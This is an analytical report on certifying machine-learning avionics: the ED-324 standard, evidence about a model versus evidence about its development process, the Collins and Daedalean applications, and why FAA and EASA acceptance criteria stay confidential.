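Machine learning engineers normally use "precision" for the share of alarms that are genuine, but Dmitriev and colleagues used it for the share of real signs that their network found, and the FAA gives it a third meaning. Such differences help explain why the joint committee spent years on its list of terms.

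When a network has only a few inputs, its error can be limited even between the data points by precision, sensitivity and data completeness together, much as in Zakrzewski's proof for fuel gauges.

A camera image is much harder, because the developer can only try to show that the data cover the relevant conditions, and MLEAP found almost no tools for that. The six characteristics cover what to measure but include no thresholds, so a company still has to agree with the FAA on how good the results must be.

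### The case for judging the model

A good development process does not guarantee a good network. Training usually starts from random weights, so a team that follows the same plan twice with the same data will normally get two networks that make different mistakes. The process records may look identical even if one network misses white trucks and the other does not.

Relying on process is easier to justify for conventional software, because careful development plausibly lowers one factor in Rushby's formula, the chance that a program is imperfect. A network that reads camera images is almost certain to be imperfect, so its safety depends on the other factor, how likely an imperfect system is to fail. Careful work on the data and training can reduce that likelihood, but only evidence about the model can show by how much. This is probably the best reason for the FAA's position, although the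 agency does not put it this way.

### The case for examining the process

A test result can mislead if nobody knows how the developer obtained it. Suppose a team trains 100 networks that all really miss 5 percent of images, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set of 1,000 images, luck alone spreads the results by a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The best of the 100 will typically seem to miss only about 3.3 percent. If the team submits that network with its score, a regulator who looks only at the finished model cannot tell that the score is too good. Records of the process would show how many networks the team tried and whether it had used the test images before.

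NASA's first F-15 network, trained on data for the wrong engine nozzles, would also have scored well for precision. Finding such a mistake before flight requires checking where the data came from, which is part of the process.

Testing also becomes impractical at higher levels. A company with two test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would take 150 years to collect the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for a major failure condition. Simulation can replace many of those hours, but the company has to show that the simulator is realistic, which again depends on how the company built and checked it.

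So a regulator needs both kinds of evidence, and neither side seems to deny this outright. EASA's objectives include performance on independent data, robustness and generalisation. Two slides in the committee's presentation to the FAA cover how the draft addresses safety at the system level, perhaps in reply to the agency's criticism. The FAA supports the drafting of the standard and wants to use such standards where they are suitable.

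The balance between measurements on the finished model and records of its data and training could reasonably depend on the assurance level. For a Level D function with clear right answers, measurements can provide most of the evidence. The FAA has suggested a separate industry standard for this approach, in which developers would validate some models as closed boxes, but its roadmap gives no date for it. At Level C, measurements alone are rarely enough, and the records become more important.

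### The cost of two approvals

ED-324 will become a common means of compliance only if both regulators recognise it, as they did with DO-178C. If the FAA accepts it but asks for additional evidence on the six characteristics, a company could still use one set of data and tests for both agencies. If the FAA does not accept it, the company may have to present the same case in a different form to each agency.

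Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could cost so much that companies give up on machine learning. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to pay for the duplicate work, so they have an interest in a single approval. But their proposals are modest. They want the regulators to run joint pilot projects, agree on common special conditions, and make fuller use of the agreement under which the EU and the United States already recognise each other's findings.

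Until then, they advise companies to make learned components modular so that they can meet the stricter of the two regulators' requirements. This is sensible for a large manufacturer, but a small company may not be able to afford it.

### Why the standard is late

Seven years is not unusual for such a document. DO-178C took almost as long, even though its committee was revising a standard the industry had used for two decades. Other European AI standards are also late. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the AI Act's requirements were postponed to ensure that the necessary standards would be in place. ED-324 has missed its own targets, but those were probably too optimistic.

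The need for consensus clearly slowed the work. To deal with 1,800 comments between the first ballot and the planned second one, the committee had to settle about eight every working day. The count does not separate objections of principle from corrections of wording. SAE's ballots and EUROCAE's consultation also have to lead to the same text. Consensus has advantages, since a standard written without the regulators might never become a means of compliance, but it also lets a long dispute over one subject hold up the rest.

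The committee has already removed the most difficult subjects, including Levels A and B, but the standard still has to cover systems as different as a small network that replaces an equation, a camera system that looks for trucks, and a tool for air traffic controllers. A shorter standard for small networks at Level D might have been ready years ago and given companies a starting point. EASA makes such a split harder by insisting that the standard cover both aircraft and air traffic control.

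Lack of experience may be the deeper problem. EASA wants the standard to reflect many real projects, and the FAA wants several similar projects before it publishes general policy, but companies hesitate to start a project without knowing the criteria. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market. The FAA's approach can break this circle by letting a first company go ahead without a standard, but that company bears the cost of working out the criteria.

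Rapid progress in AI is a weaker explanation, because the first issue deals with frozen networks and supervised learning, and NASA flew a network of that kind in 1999. But new techniques do compete for attention. EASA has moved on to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and its September 2026 conference also covered large language models. The experts who could finish the guidance on simple networks are probably the same people everyone wants to consult about the new systems.

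Caution is a good reason to exclude Levels A and B. Nobody has shown how to demonstrate that a camera network is reliable enough for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and a standard that implied otherwise would be dangerous. The same argument does not justify a long wait for a standard at Level D. Both regulators allow Level D projects to proceed on criteria agreed case by case, but each applicant then has to do more of the work that could have been done once for everyone in a standard.

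## The first applications for approval

Two companies have sought approval for a neural network publicly enough for outsiders to follow their progress. Collins Aerospace chose an easy function, and the FAA had agreed to a means of compliance by 2025. Daedalean, EASA's partner on the CoDANN reports, chose a much harder function, and regulators have had its application since December 2021. Neither company seems to have announced an approved product.

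### A network that recommends a cruise level

An airliner burns the least fuel at an altitude that depends mainly on its weight, the wind and the temperature. The best altitude rises during the flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. A conventional program can calculate it, but slowly. Collins trained a compact neural network to give the answer instead, and called the function Recommended Cruise Level.

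The network only makes a suggestion, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. A poor suggestion would usually waste some fuel, so the function needs only Level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel discussion at which Kyle Ford, a senior engineer at Collins, said the function offered pilots nothing new because the goal was to test the certification path. Testing it took more than a year of work with the FAA.

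Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it covered three subjects:

- **Design and use:** the structure of the network, what it is for, and its operational design domain.
- **Training:** which data Collins used, how it collected and selected them, and which tools and settings it used to train the network.
- **Test results:** evidence that the trained network is accurate and reliable enough for an advisory function.

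Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. The network did not get easier treatment for being a small part of a larger program. The agreement covers several technical standard orders (TSOs), so Collins can apparently use the same argument for more than one kind of equipment.

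Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed machine learning "can be certified under existing processes". That goes too far, since an issue paper settles only how a company may show compliance, and a product would still need a TSO authorisation and approval for installation. Darren Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's two co-authors, also works for Collins. Neither their paper nor Evans's article mentions an authorised product containing the network, and there is no sign of one since. The text of the agreement is not public, so other companies know what kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but not how good the results had to be.

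### Runway guidance with the FAA

Daedalean started with a research project. From September 2020 to September 2021 it worked with the FAA on a camera system that guides small aircraft to a runway. Many small airfields have no radio landing aids, and a camera could also serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone jams it. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe how the system works:

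1. A camera under the wing takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second.
2. A neural network looks for runways in the image, and conventional software tracks the one the pilot has selected.
3. The system cuts out the area around that runway and resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels.
4. A second network describes the runway's outline with six numbers, such as the angle between its two sides. It also estimates how uncertain each number is.
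5. Conventional software combines the six numbers with the runway's width, which it looks up in a database, to calculate the aircraft's position.
6. A filter smooths the results, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

This design uses neural networks only for the part that nobody can program, which is finding the runway and its edges. Ordinary software then does the geometry. The design also makes some errors easy to see, because the display draws the calculated outline over the camera image. If the lines lie on the real edges of the runway, the calculated position must be right, as long as the database is correct.

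The database matters because a narrow runway nearby looks much like a wide one further away. The calculated distance is proportional to the width, so if the database listed a 32-metre runway as 30 metres wide, an aircraft 1,600 metres away would appear to be 1,500 metres away. The calculated height would be too low by the same proportion, but the calculated approach angle would still be right. A small error of this kind occurred in the tests, and the system slightly underestimated both distance and height.

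The team limited the system to daylight, with the sun at least five degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least four kilometres. The system was meant to provide guidance from about 3.7 kilometres to about 0.6 kilometres from the runway. On 31 March 2021, FAA staff watched a Cessna 182 fly 18 test approaches over two flights in Florida, not counting each flight's final landing.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
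|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with short interruptions during sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance despite strong glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began closer to the runway as the light faded |

The two failures at Vero Beach happened because a parallel runway came into view first. The system estimated that its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is much better than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The FAA's pilots noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway that they could see. The camera's exposure time was limited to five milliseconds, which made its images darker than the pilots' view, and some of these approaches were outside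 the limits for daylight.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. They support the claim about failures well, tracing most problems to a specific cause. For example, the interruptions during sharp turns happened because the prototype computer was so slow that it could look for runways only every 1.4 seconds.

The tests provide much less evidence about how often the system would fail. Even 18 perfect approaches would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 15 percent of approaches. The team had no precise measurement of the aircraft's position, so it compared the results with GPS, which it assumed could be wrong by 10 metres. It also flew without the component meant to reject unfamiliar images, because that component was unfinished. The study was good practice for certification, but a real application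 would need far more evidence.

### Traffic detection

PilotEye, the product that Daedalean took to the regulators, uses a camera to look for other aircraft and warns the pilot about them. Many gliders, drones and balloons do not transmit their position, so the traffic displays in today's cockpits cannot show them. PilotEye is a Level C system with a frozen network.

According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, the American avionics company Avidyne formally applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the project at the same time. Avidyne was responsible for the application and most of the hardware, and Daedalean for the neural networks, the other software and a custom-programmed chip. To test the system, Daedalean's engineers create hundreds of situations from real and simulated video, varying the weather and the positions of the two aircraft.

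The project began quickly. By April 2022, it had an issue paper from the FAA and a certification review item from EASA, according to an undated roadmap from Daedalean. The company expected Level C approval for both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023. It planned to raise landing guidance to Level B in 2024, so that the system could land an aircraft in an emergency. Daedalean's brochure *The vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit* also gave 2023 as PilotEye's launch year. But Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the target date at some risk.

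The date passed without a certificate. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), an article that reads like company publicity, reported that the regulators had completed two of their four audits and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same target in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). The AIN article also covers a second version of the product, Ailumina Vista, for helicopters.

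That schedule was ambitious, because the first two audits had taken about three and a half years, which left six months for the other two. In a normal software project, the four audits cover, in order, the plans, the development work, the testing, and whether everything is complete. So even after two successful audits, the regulators might not have judged the most difficult evidence, which must show that the network detects enough aircraft in enough different conditions.

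The latest detailed account is *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the American pilots' association. It still reports two completed audits, with the third due to start in summer 2025. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tried the new methods in practice before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were following each other's progress to make sure they agreed. This coordination probably slowed the process, but it could spare later applicants some of the duplicate work that Bezzecchi and colleagues fear.

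### The sale to Destinus

Destinus, a European maker of military drones and cruise missiles, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean. Destinus (2026) reported on 5 January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs, or about $225 million. It plans to use Daedalean's technology to navigate without satellites, guide interceptors and missiles, and coordinate swarms of drones. Gouverneur became its chief military programme officer.

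Destinus says that the work on civil aviation will continue, but many of the military products do not need a civil certificate, so the new owner can earn money from the technology without finishing the application. The sale may have lowered the project's priority. It cannot have caused the original delay, because PilotEye had missed its 2023 target long before the sale.

The announcement also describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" but names no certificate, aircraft or regulator. If Daedalean had obtained the world's first approval of this kind in the last weeks of 2025, Destinus would surely have made it the headline. The application has probably not succeeded so far, and there is no public information on whether the third audit is complete or whether the companies are still pursuing the application.

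### Has EASA approved anything?

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They mention applications from several aircraft and equipment makers without naming the companies. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun alerting, followed by traffic detection, as likely candidates for the following 12 months.

A runway overrun system warns pilots when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. EASA approved one in July 2026 for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners, after the Brazilian regulator had certified it earlier in the year, but this does not appear to be the approval Dubois had in mind. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that check whether the remaining distance is long enough, using the aircraft's speed,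 weight, flap setting and braking ability and the condition of the runway. The article does not mention machine learning, and conventional software can do this calculation.

Ryan's report on EASA's September 2026 AI conference in Cologne describes draft rules and a contest for AI projects, which EASA called the AI Olympics. It mentions no first approval, although the conference would have been a natural place to present one. Ten of the contest's 50 entries reached the final, which is not a form of approval. They included a cockpit system that helps crews compare their options and a tool that helps engineers with certification paperwork.

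EASA therefore seems not to have approved any learned function for use in an aircraft by early December 2026. A company could have received an approval without announcing it, but this is unlikely because being first would be such good publicity. The table lists the known candidates.

| Function | Company | Level | Regulator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended cruise level | Collins Aerospace | D | FAA | Means of compliance agreed; no authorised equipment reported |
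| Traffic detection, aeroplanes (PilotEye) | Avidyne and Daedalean | C | FAA and EASA | Two of four audits complete in 2025; no certificate reported |
| Traffic detection, helicopters (Ailumina Vista) | Daedalean | C | FAA and EASA | Same as PilotEye |
| Landing guidance as advice to the pilot | Daedalean | C | FAA and EASA | Planned for 2023; no certificate reported |
| Runway overrun alerting, E-Jet E2 | Embraer | Not reported | EASA and Brazil's ANAC | Approved in 2026, but apparently conventional software |

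More difficult functions are further from approval. The Level A runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues examined for the FAA exists only as a research example.

### Does assurance need to be reinvented?

"I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," Ford told the panel. He argued that engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how they built it. A pilot does not care whether a neural network or ordinary software produced a recommendation, as long as it works and any failure triggers a warning. Ford also stressed that the network is frozen.

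The hazard assessment and the assurance levels work the same way for a neural network as for any other software. Balduzzi and colleagues compared DO-178C with the W-shaped process and found that the parts on configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the regulator needed no additional evidence. For testing, however, they added an analysis of whether the test images cover the operating conditions. Cofer (2023) had already said in a talk that structural coverage does not work for neural networks and that the traceability objectives are irrelevant to them.

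The two Collins engineers disagree less than they seem to, because Ford's project was Level D and so avoided most of the problems that Cofer described. Even so, Collins and the FAA needed more than a year and a special agreement for a function that does little harm when it is wrong. The FAA needs issue papers only where its published guidance falls short, although Ford could argue that they are themselves an established method.

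The cruise-level project shows that the FAA will accept a neural network in principle. It also gives other companies a model for their first white paper and the agency's staff some practice. It is much weaker evidence for camera systems, partly because engineers can check the cruise-level network against a conventional calculation. If that calculation took one second per case, a hundred processors could work through a million cases in less than three hours. If the network were close enough to the right answer every time, Collins could be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than three cases in a million, provided that the cases resemble real flights.

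A traffic detector is not based on such a calculation, and its test cases cost much more. Jon Damush, the head of the avionics company uAvionix, told the same panel that engineers at Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera-based system. If they had instead used all of these encounters as independent tests, and the system had missed none, they could have shown only that it misses fewer than about one aircraft in 5,700. Simulated video can add many more encounters if it is realistic enough.

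Pilots can also catch a wrong cruise level more easily than a missed aircraft. A pilot who sees a strange cruise level on the display can compare it with the flight plan and ignore it. When a traffic detector misses a glider, the display looks the same as it does in an empty sky. The pilot may still see the glider, but the detector is most useful when the pilot has not, and glare or haze can hide the glider from both the pilot and the detector. Daedalean can fairly answer that PilotEye adds to the pilot's own lookout, but this holds only as long as pilots keep looking outside as carefully as before.

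Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, seemed more aware of these difficulties than Ford. Joby's automated flight system uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, all of which depend on perceiving the world outside. It uses conventional methods for the rest. Durand told the panel that developers must prove their training data represent the weather, light and geometry that the aircraft will encounter. He called this hard but manageable with rigour and documentation, which may be optimistic, because EASA's MLEAP project found almost no tools for it.

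Daedalean's landing study also shows how quickly the requirements can rise when the same technology gets a more important job. Balduzzi and colleagues assigned assurance levels to the system's functions for two uses:

| Function | Advising a pilot | Landing without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the runway | D | D |
| Giving guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

With a pilot on board in clear daylight, wrong guidance is only a major failure, because the pilot can look out of the window and correct the approach. Without a pilot, undetected wrong guidance could fly the aircraft into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues say the version without a pilot would need an independent system to check the guidance against other sensors. The cruise-level function doesn't need such a system, so approving it would not show whether one works.

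## Why assessment criteria stay unpublished

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how much evidence is enough for one neural network, but other companies cannot read the agreement. No rule makes such agreements secret, and the FAA may release a finished issue paper after removing the company's confidential information. But little might remain, because the FAA writes its criteria around one company's design.

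### How criteria become private

The FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014), a circular for applicants, describes how an issue paper develops in four stages:

1. FAA staff state the problem and its background, for which they need the applicant's description of the design.
2. The FAA adds its position, including what the applicant must do.
3. The applicant responds, and the FAA usually copies the response into the paper word for word.
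4. The FAA writes a conclusion with the final requirements. It tries to reach agreement first but can decide alone, and it will not approve the product until the applicant complies.

The finished paper therefore mixes the regulator's requirements with the company's description of its product. In conventional engineering, the two are often easy to separate. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers and Development of Equivalent Levels* (2014), an order for the agency's staff, includes a sample paper about titanium engine mounts. The mounts must carry their loads for 15 minutes in a 2,000-degree flame. Another company could use the same test and would learn almost nothing from it about the mounts except that they are titanium.

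Criteria for a neural network can reveal much more, because they depend on what the network does and where it is meant to work. Suppose the runway alert must detect a vehicle two metres wide from 1,500 metres away. From that distance, the vehicle takes up about 0.076 degrees of the camera's view. A competitor may know from its own work that a network needs about ten pixels across a vehicle, and from a brochure that the camera covers 40 degrees. The competitor can then calculate that the image is about

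40 / 0.076 × 10 ≈ 5,300 pixels wide.

The required number of test images and airports would similarly show how much the company had to spend on data.

### What the FAA may release

The FAA treats an open issue paper as internal advice and withholds it as far as the law allows. A closed paper records a final position, so the agency may release it. Under the order, staff must first consult the applicant and remove proprietary information "to the applicant's satisfaction". Staff can also keep details out of the paper by referring to other documents in the project file. This makes the paper easier to release, but the figures readers want may be in a report they cannot get.

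An outsider can request a paper under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, courts asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 (law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm*, 2019).

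The case was about food-stamp sales at individual grocery shops. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Under this holding, a company no longer has to prove that publishing its accuracy figures would help a competitor.

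The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this ruling to aircraft certification in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). A passengers' group had requested the documents that the FAA used when it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after two crashes. The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them, and the court upheld that decision.

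Boeing argued that even tables of contents gave competitors "a roadmap to the methods, logic, and techniques" it used to obtain certification. Where FAA experts disagreed with Boeing's objections, Boeing withdrew them and the FAA released the material.

The passengers' group also requested the FAA's own comments, which the agency could not have "obtained" from Boeing. But the D.C. Circuit held that Exemption 4 still protects a company's information when an agency includes it in its own writing. According to the Justice Department's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, the lower court had accepted that the comments "could allow others to extrapolate" Boeing's information. The FAA withheld two documents with such comments in full and released two others with redactions.

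The group argued that Boeing's means of compliance were "secret law", which agencies may not create. The court disagreed because Boeing had developed these methods for the 737 MAX, and no regulation required the FAA to let anyone use them for another aircraft. The court did not decide whether the ban on secret law can ever override Exemption 4.

This reasoning suits the first neural network of its kind, but it weakens with each later applicant. If the FAA judged another company's network by the figures it agreed on with Collins, those figures would start to look like general policy. The case also mainly concerned documents Boeing had written, whereas an issue paper's conclusion is the FAA's own requirement. The court expects that agencies can often release at least part of their own comments, so a request for the Collins paper might produce something useful.

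Officials have a personal reason to be cautious, because the *Trade Secrets Act*, as published by the Commerce Department, makes it a crime to disclose confidential information without legal authority. According to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, to convict a federal employee, prosecutors must prove that the employee knew agency policy or the law forbade the disclosure. That might not be difficult to prove at the FAA, where another order bars staff from releasing an applicant's design and test data without written permission. If an official withholds too much, the main risk is a lawsuit against the agency.

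Companies can lose this protection by sharing information. Public Citizen's *District Court Rules That Outdated Documents Are Not ‘Trade Secrets’ Under FOIA* describes a dispute over the certification records of an old Fairchild aircraft. In 1955, Fairchild allowed the government to lend the records to people who wanted to repair their aircraft. It withdrew its permission in 1997, but a court ruled that the documents had already stopped being secret. Similarly, Collins could hardly claim secrecy for facts that its own engineer has published about its cruise-level project.

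### The European rules

EASA records similar agreements in certification review items (CRIs). Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to request documents from EU bodies, including EASA. The agency must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. It may also withhold internal documents about an undecided question if releasing them would seriously harm its decision-making.

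Exemption 4 contains no such public-interest test, so a European requester has an argument that an American one lacks. But the requester must show why the public needs a particular document, and a general wish for openness is rarely enough. EASA also normally has to consult a company before releasing that company's documents, unless it is clear whether they should be released.

### Why special conditions are public

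The public learns more when a regulator decides that the existing rules do not cover a design. The FAA then drafts a special condition in an issue paper and publishes the proposed text for comment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. EASA also consults the public on special conditions. Regulators disclose these conditions even though each applies to only one project, so a requirement need not be secret just because it was written for a single product.

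The FAA considers its existing rules adequate for frozen networks, so a company does not normally need a special condition to install one. The agency uses an issue paper to settle how the company can show compliance, even if the answer sets a national precedent. Relying on existing rules in this way helps keep the criteria private.

A special condition might omit the most useful figures. For example, it could require the runway alert to detect obstacles reliably but leave the permitted miss rate to a separate means of compliance. The public comments may also be incomplete, because the FAA keeps any proprietary information in them in a separate file. The rule is quoted by ARSA, which represents American aircraft repair stations (ARSA, 2021).

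The FAA has a more suitable model in its memorandums on equivalent levels of safety. It uses these when a design does not meet the exact wording of a rule but has other features that make it equally safe. The full discussion is in an issue paper, but the FAA publishes a memorandum that explains the decision without proprietary information. Staff prepare the memorandum while writing the issue paper's conclusion, so it probably adds little work.

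The order does not require a public summary for an ordinary means of compliance. For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.2010-1* (2017) lists issue papers among the documents that record the agency's acceptance of a method, alongside advisory circulars, policy statements and industry standards. A company can read the circulars and policy statements but may not know that a relevant issue paper exists.

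### What outsiders can learn about the Collins agreement

Most of what the public knows about this issue paper comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, who describe the subjects it covers but give almost no figures.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Recommends a cruise level to the pilot; Level D | The exact limits of its operational design domain |
| Network | Compact; replaces a slow calculation | Its structure and weights |
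| Training data | Collins explained how it collected and selected them | The data, their quantity and how well they cover flight conditions |
| Tests | Collins supplied results on accuracy and reliability | The results and the required thresholds |
| Agreement | Project number; covers several kinds of equipment | The FAA's reasoning and any conditions it set |

Collins has good reasons to protect the weights and training data, but a competitor could not rebuild the network from the accuracy threshold. If the FAA required, for example, the network to be within 1,000 feet of the conventional calculation in 99 percent of cases, a competitor would learn from that threshold how accurate its own network had to be.

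Collins might still object, because it spent more than a year reaching the agreement and publication could spare a competitor some of that work. Exemption 4 might protect the threshold if Collins proposed it and has kept it private. The FAA would have a weaker case for withholding a threshold it chose itself, unless the number revealed something about Collins's design.

Competitors cannot reuse the Collins agreement either, because FAA procedures let an approved issue paper carry over to a new project only if the applicant is the same. But FAA reviewers compare new issue papers with similar ones from other projects, so the agreement may still influence how the FAA judges a competitor's network, even though the competitor cannot read it.

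### Standards and drafts

Anyone can buy a published industry standard, but copyright limits how they can share it. The price is minor for a company planning to spend years on certification, but it can be a barrier for an independent researcher. Copyright protects only the wording, so people who have bought DO-178C can explain its objectives to others.

Much of the public discussion of the draft standard, ED-324, depends on summaries that most readers cannot check. Non-members had to register with EUROCAE to read the draft during its 2025 consultation. SAE International and EUROCAE put a notice on the slides they presented to the FAA that August, prohibiting further use or distribution without SAE's permission. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn readers not to rely on their description as a definitive account of the standard.

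Courts have given the public more access to standards used in law. In September 2023, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law online for non-commercial purposes. One of the publishers that had sued it was ASTM International, which publishes the aviation standard for runtime assurance. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to four toy safety standards because they were part of EU law.

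Neither decision clearly applies to ED-324. The FAA normally recognises such standards in advisory circulars, which are optional, rather than incorporating them into regulations. The European toy standards were also optional, but toys that met them were legally presumed safe. A requester could argue that a standard recognised by EASA has a similar effect, but the court did not consider aviation.

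### Reports and data that companies control

Joint research is not always published in full. EASA and Daedalean's first report was 135 pages, but the public version is a 104-page extract. Cima and colleagues also published their second report as an extract. The edition with an appendix on graphics processors is dated January 2024, more than two and a half years after the project ended.

EASA staff helped write the second report, but Daedalean owns the copyright, and anyone reproducing more than a citation needs its written consent. The report also warns readers not to expect future approvals based on its contents, so other companies can learn from EASA's thinking but cannot hold the agency to it.

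Research groups also choose whether to publish their reports. AVSI released its AFE 87 report in 2020 because the project's members agreed to, hoping to encourage further research. The project examined what performance an applicant should demonstrate and how to tell whether training data are correct and complete. Every applicant needs answers to these questions, but the members could have kept theirs private.

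Companies have a stronger reason to withhold training data, because data are expensive to collect and easy to copy. A competitor with Iris Automation's recordings of 17,000 encounters, for example, could avoid much of the flying needed to collect its own.

Withholding data and code makes research harder to check. Christensen and colleagues studied safety nets for collision avoidance and found that an earlier team had not disclosed the details needed to reproduce its results. The earlier team's networks took up at least 122 MB and its stored corrections less than 0.2 MB, whereas the corrections took up most of the memory in Christensen and colleagues' new system for climbs and descents. They attribute the difference to the earlier team's large networks and coarser division of the inputs, but nobody can rerun the earlier study to confirm this. Christensen and colleagues published their own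 code so that others can check their results.

### The case for confidentiality

The best argument for confidentiality is that the first applicant pays to find out what the regulator will accept. If competitors could use what it learned for free, each company would have a reason to wait for another to apply. Boeing made a related point in the 737 MAX case when it listed certification methods among the information that would help its competitors. This argument matters for neural networks because there have been so few applicants.

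Another argument is that people speak more openly in private. Congress used this argument to justify protecting safety information that companies give the FAA voluntarily. The FAA quotes a congressional report predicting "a reluctance to share such information" if the public could see and misinterpret it. NATA (2025), an American aviation business association, supported protecting information from two more voluntary safety programmes for similar reasons.

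This argument is weaker for certification, because a company must submit evidence to get its product approved. It is stronger for early discussions, when a company can choose whether to show the regulator an unfinished idea or a failed test. The FAA can keep those discussions confidential and still publish the final criteria.

Publishing too early could also set a bad precedent. A threshold suitable for a network that suggests cruise levels might be dangerously low for one that detects traffic, yet other companies could cite it because no other figure exists. The FAA wants experience from several similar projects before it issues general policy. But it could reduce the risk of a threshold being misapplied by publishing the hazard assessment and limits of use alongside it. The FAA already publishes special conditions that apply to only one project.

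### What secrecy costs

The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Issues Papers* (2010) objected to "secret rules" long before companies applied for approval of neural networks. The association, which represents parts distributors, argued that it was unfair to hold later applicants to standards the FAA had developed privately with another company. It also complained that there was no apparent way to search earlier papers for precedents, so two FAA offices could adopt conflicting policies. Companies had reported year-long delays while waiting for an issue paper.

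The FAA's 2014 order addresses part of this complaint by requiring central staff to compare similar papers. This should make decisions more consistent, but applicants still cannot check whether the FAA treats them the same as other applicants.

The Aviation Suppliers Association wanted the FAA to put any issue paper that created a new standard through formal rulemaking. This would be fairer to later applicants, but it could delay the first project considerably. The association also asked the FAA to publish every paper that sets or changes policy, which is more practical if the FAA can remove confidential details.

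Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes. A regulator might count 100,000 video frames as independent trials even though they came from only 56 approaches. An outside statistician could point out the error only if the criterion and the origin of the frames were public. Six aviation safety experts supported the passengers' group in the 737 MAX case, so qualified people want to examine such evidence.

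### Ways to publish more

Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that regulators publish more detailed issue papers and CRIs for common uses of AI. This fits the FAA's procedures, under which repeated use of an identical issue paper is a sign that the policy is ready for general guidance. But there have been too few neural network cases to establish such a pattern. Only one agreement for a cruise-level network is known, so a generic issue paper would repeat the Collins paper with the company's name removed.

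The FAA could avoid this problem by publishing how to calculate a threshold instead of the threshold it agreed with one company. Pai's work on no-entry signs, which derives an error rate per image from a safety target, is an example of such a calculation. Other companies could follow the same steps with their own hazard assessments and frame rates, and the example would not reveal details of anyone's product. The FAA would still have to say which assumptions it accepts, especially about correlated images.

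Public case studies would help too. GE's runway alignment study and the runway sign classifier study describe their systems and evidence in far more detail than Collins has, but neither includes a regulator's decision on a real application. The FAA or EASA could explain which evidence would be sufficient for a fictional Level D product, and which would not, without revealing company secrets. The worked examples planned for ED-324 could serve a similar purpose, though a committee cannot promise that a regulator will accept them.

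Researchers can also share data. LARD, a public dataset for vision-based landing created by French researchers, contains runway images generated from Google Earth and labelled frames from real landing videos. Several teams could apply the same proposed criteria to these images and check whether they reach the same conclusions, as a mature method requires. But LARD's labels mark runways, not obstacles, so teams could not use it to test whether the runway alert detects trucks.

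Public images are also poor for final testing, because developers can train on them or keep adjusting their networks until the score improves. A regulator or independent laboratory could publish the pass mark and the rules for choosing test images, but keep the images private. It would have to replace them regularly, since each result gives developers some information about the test. Collecting new images would be expensive, and a set made for one company's camera might not suit another's.
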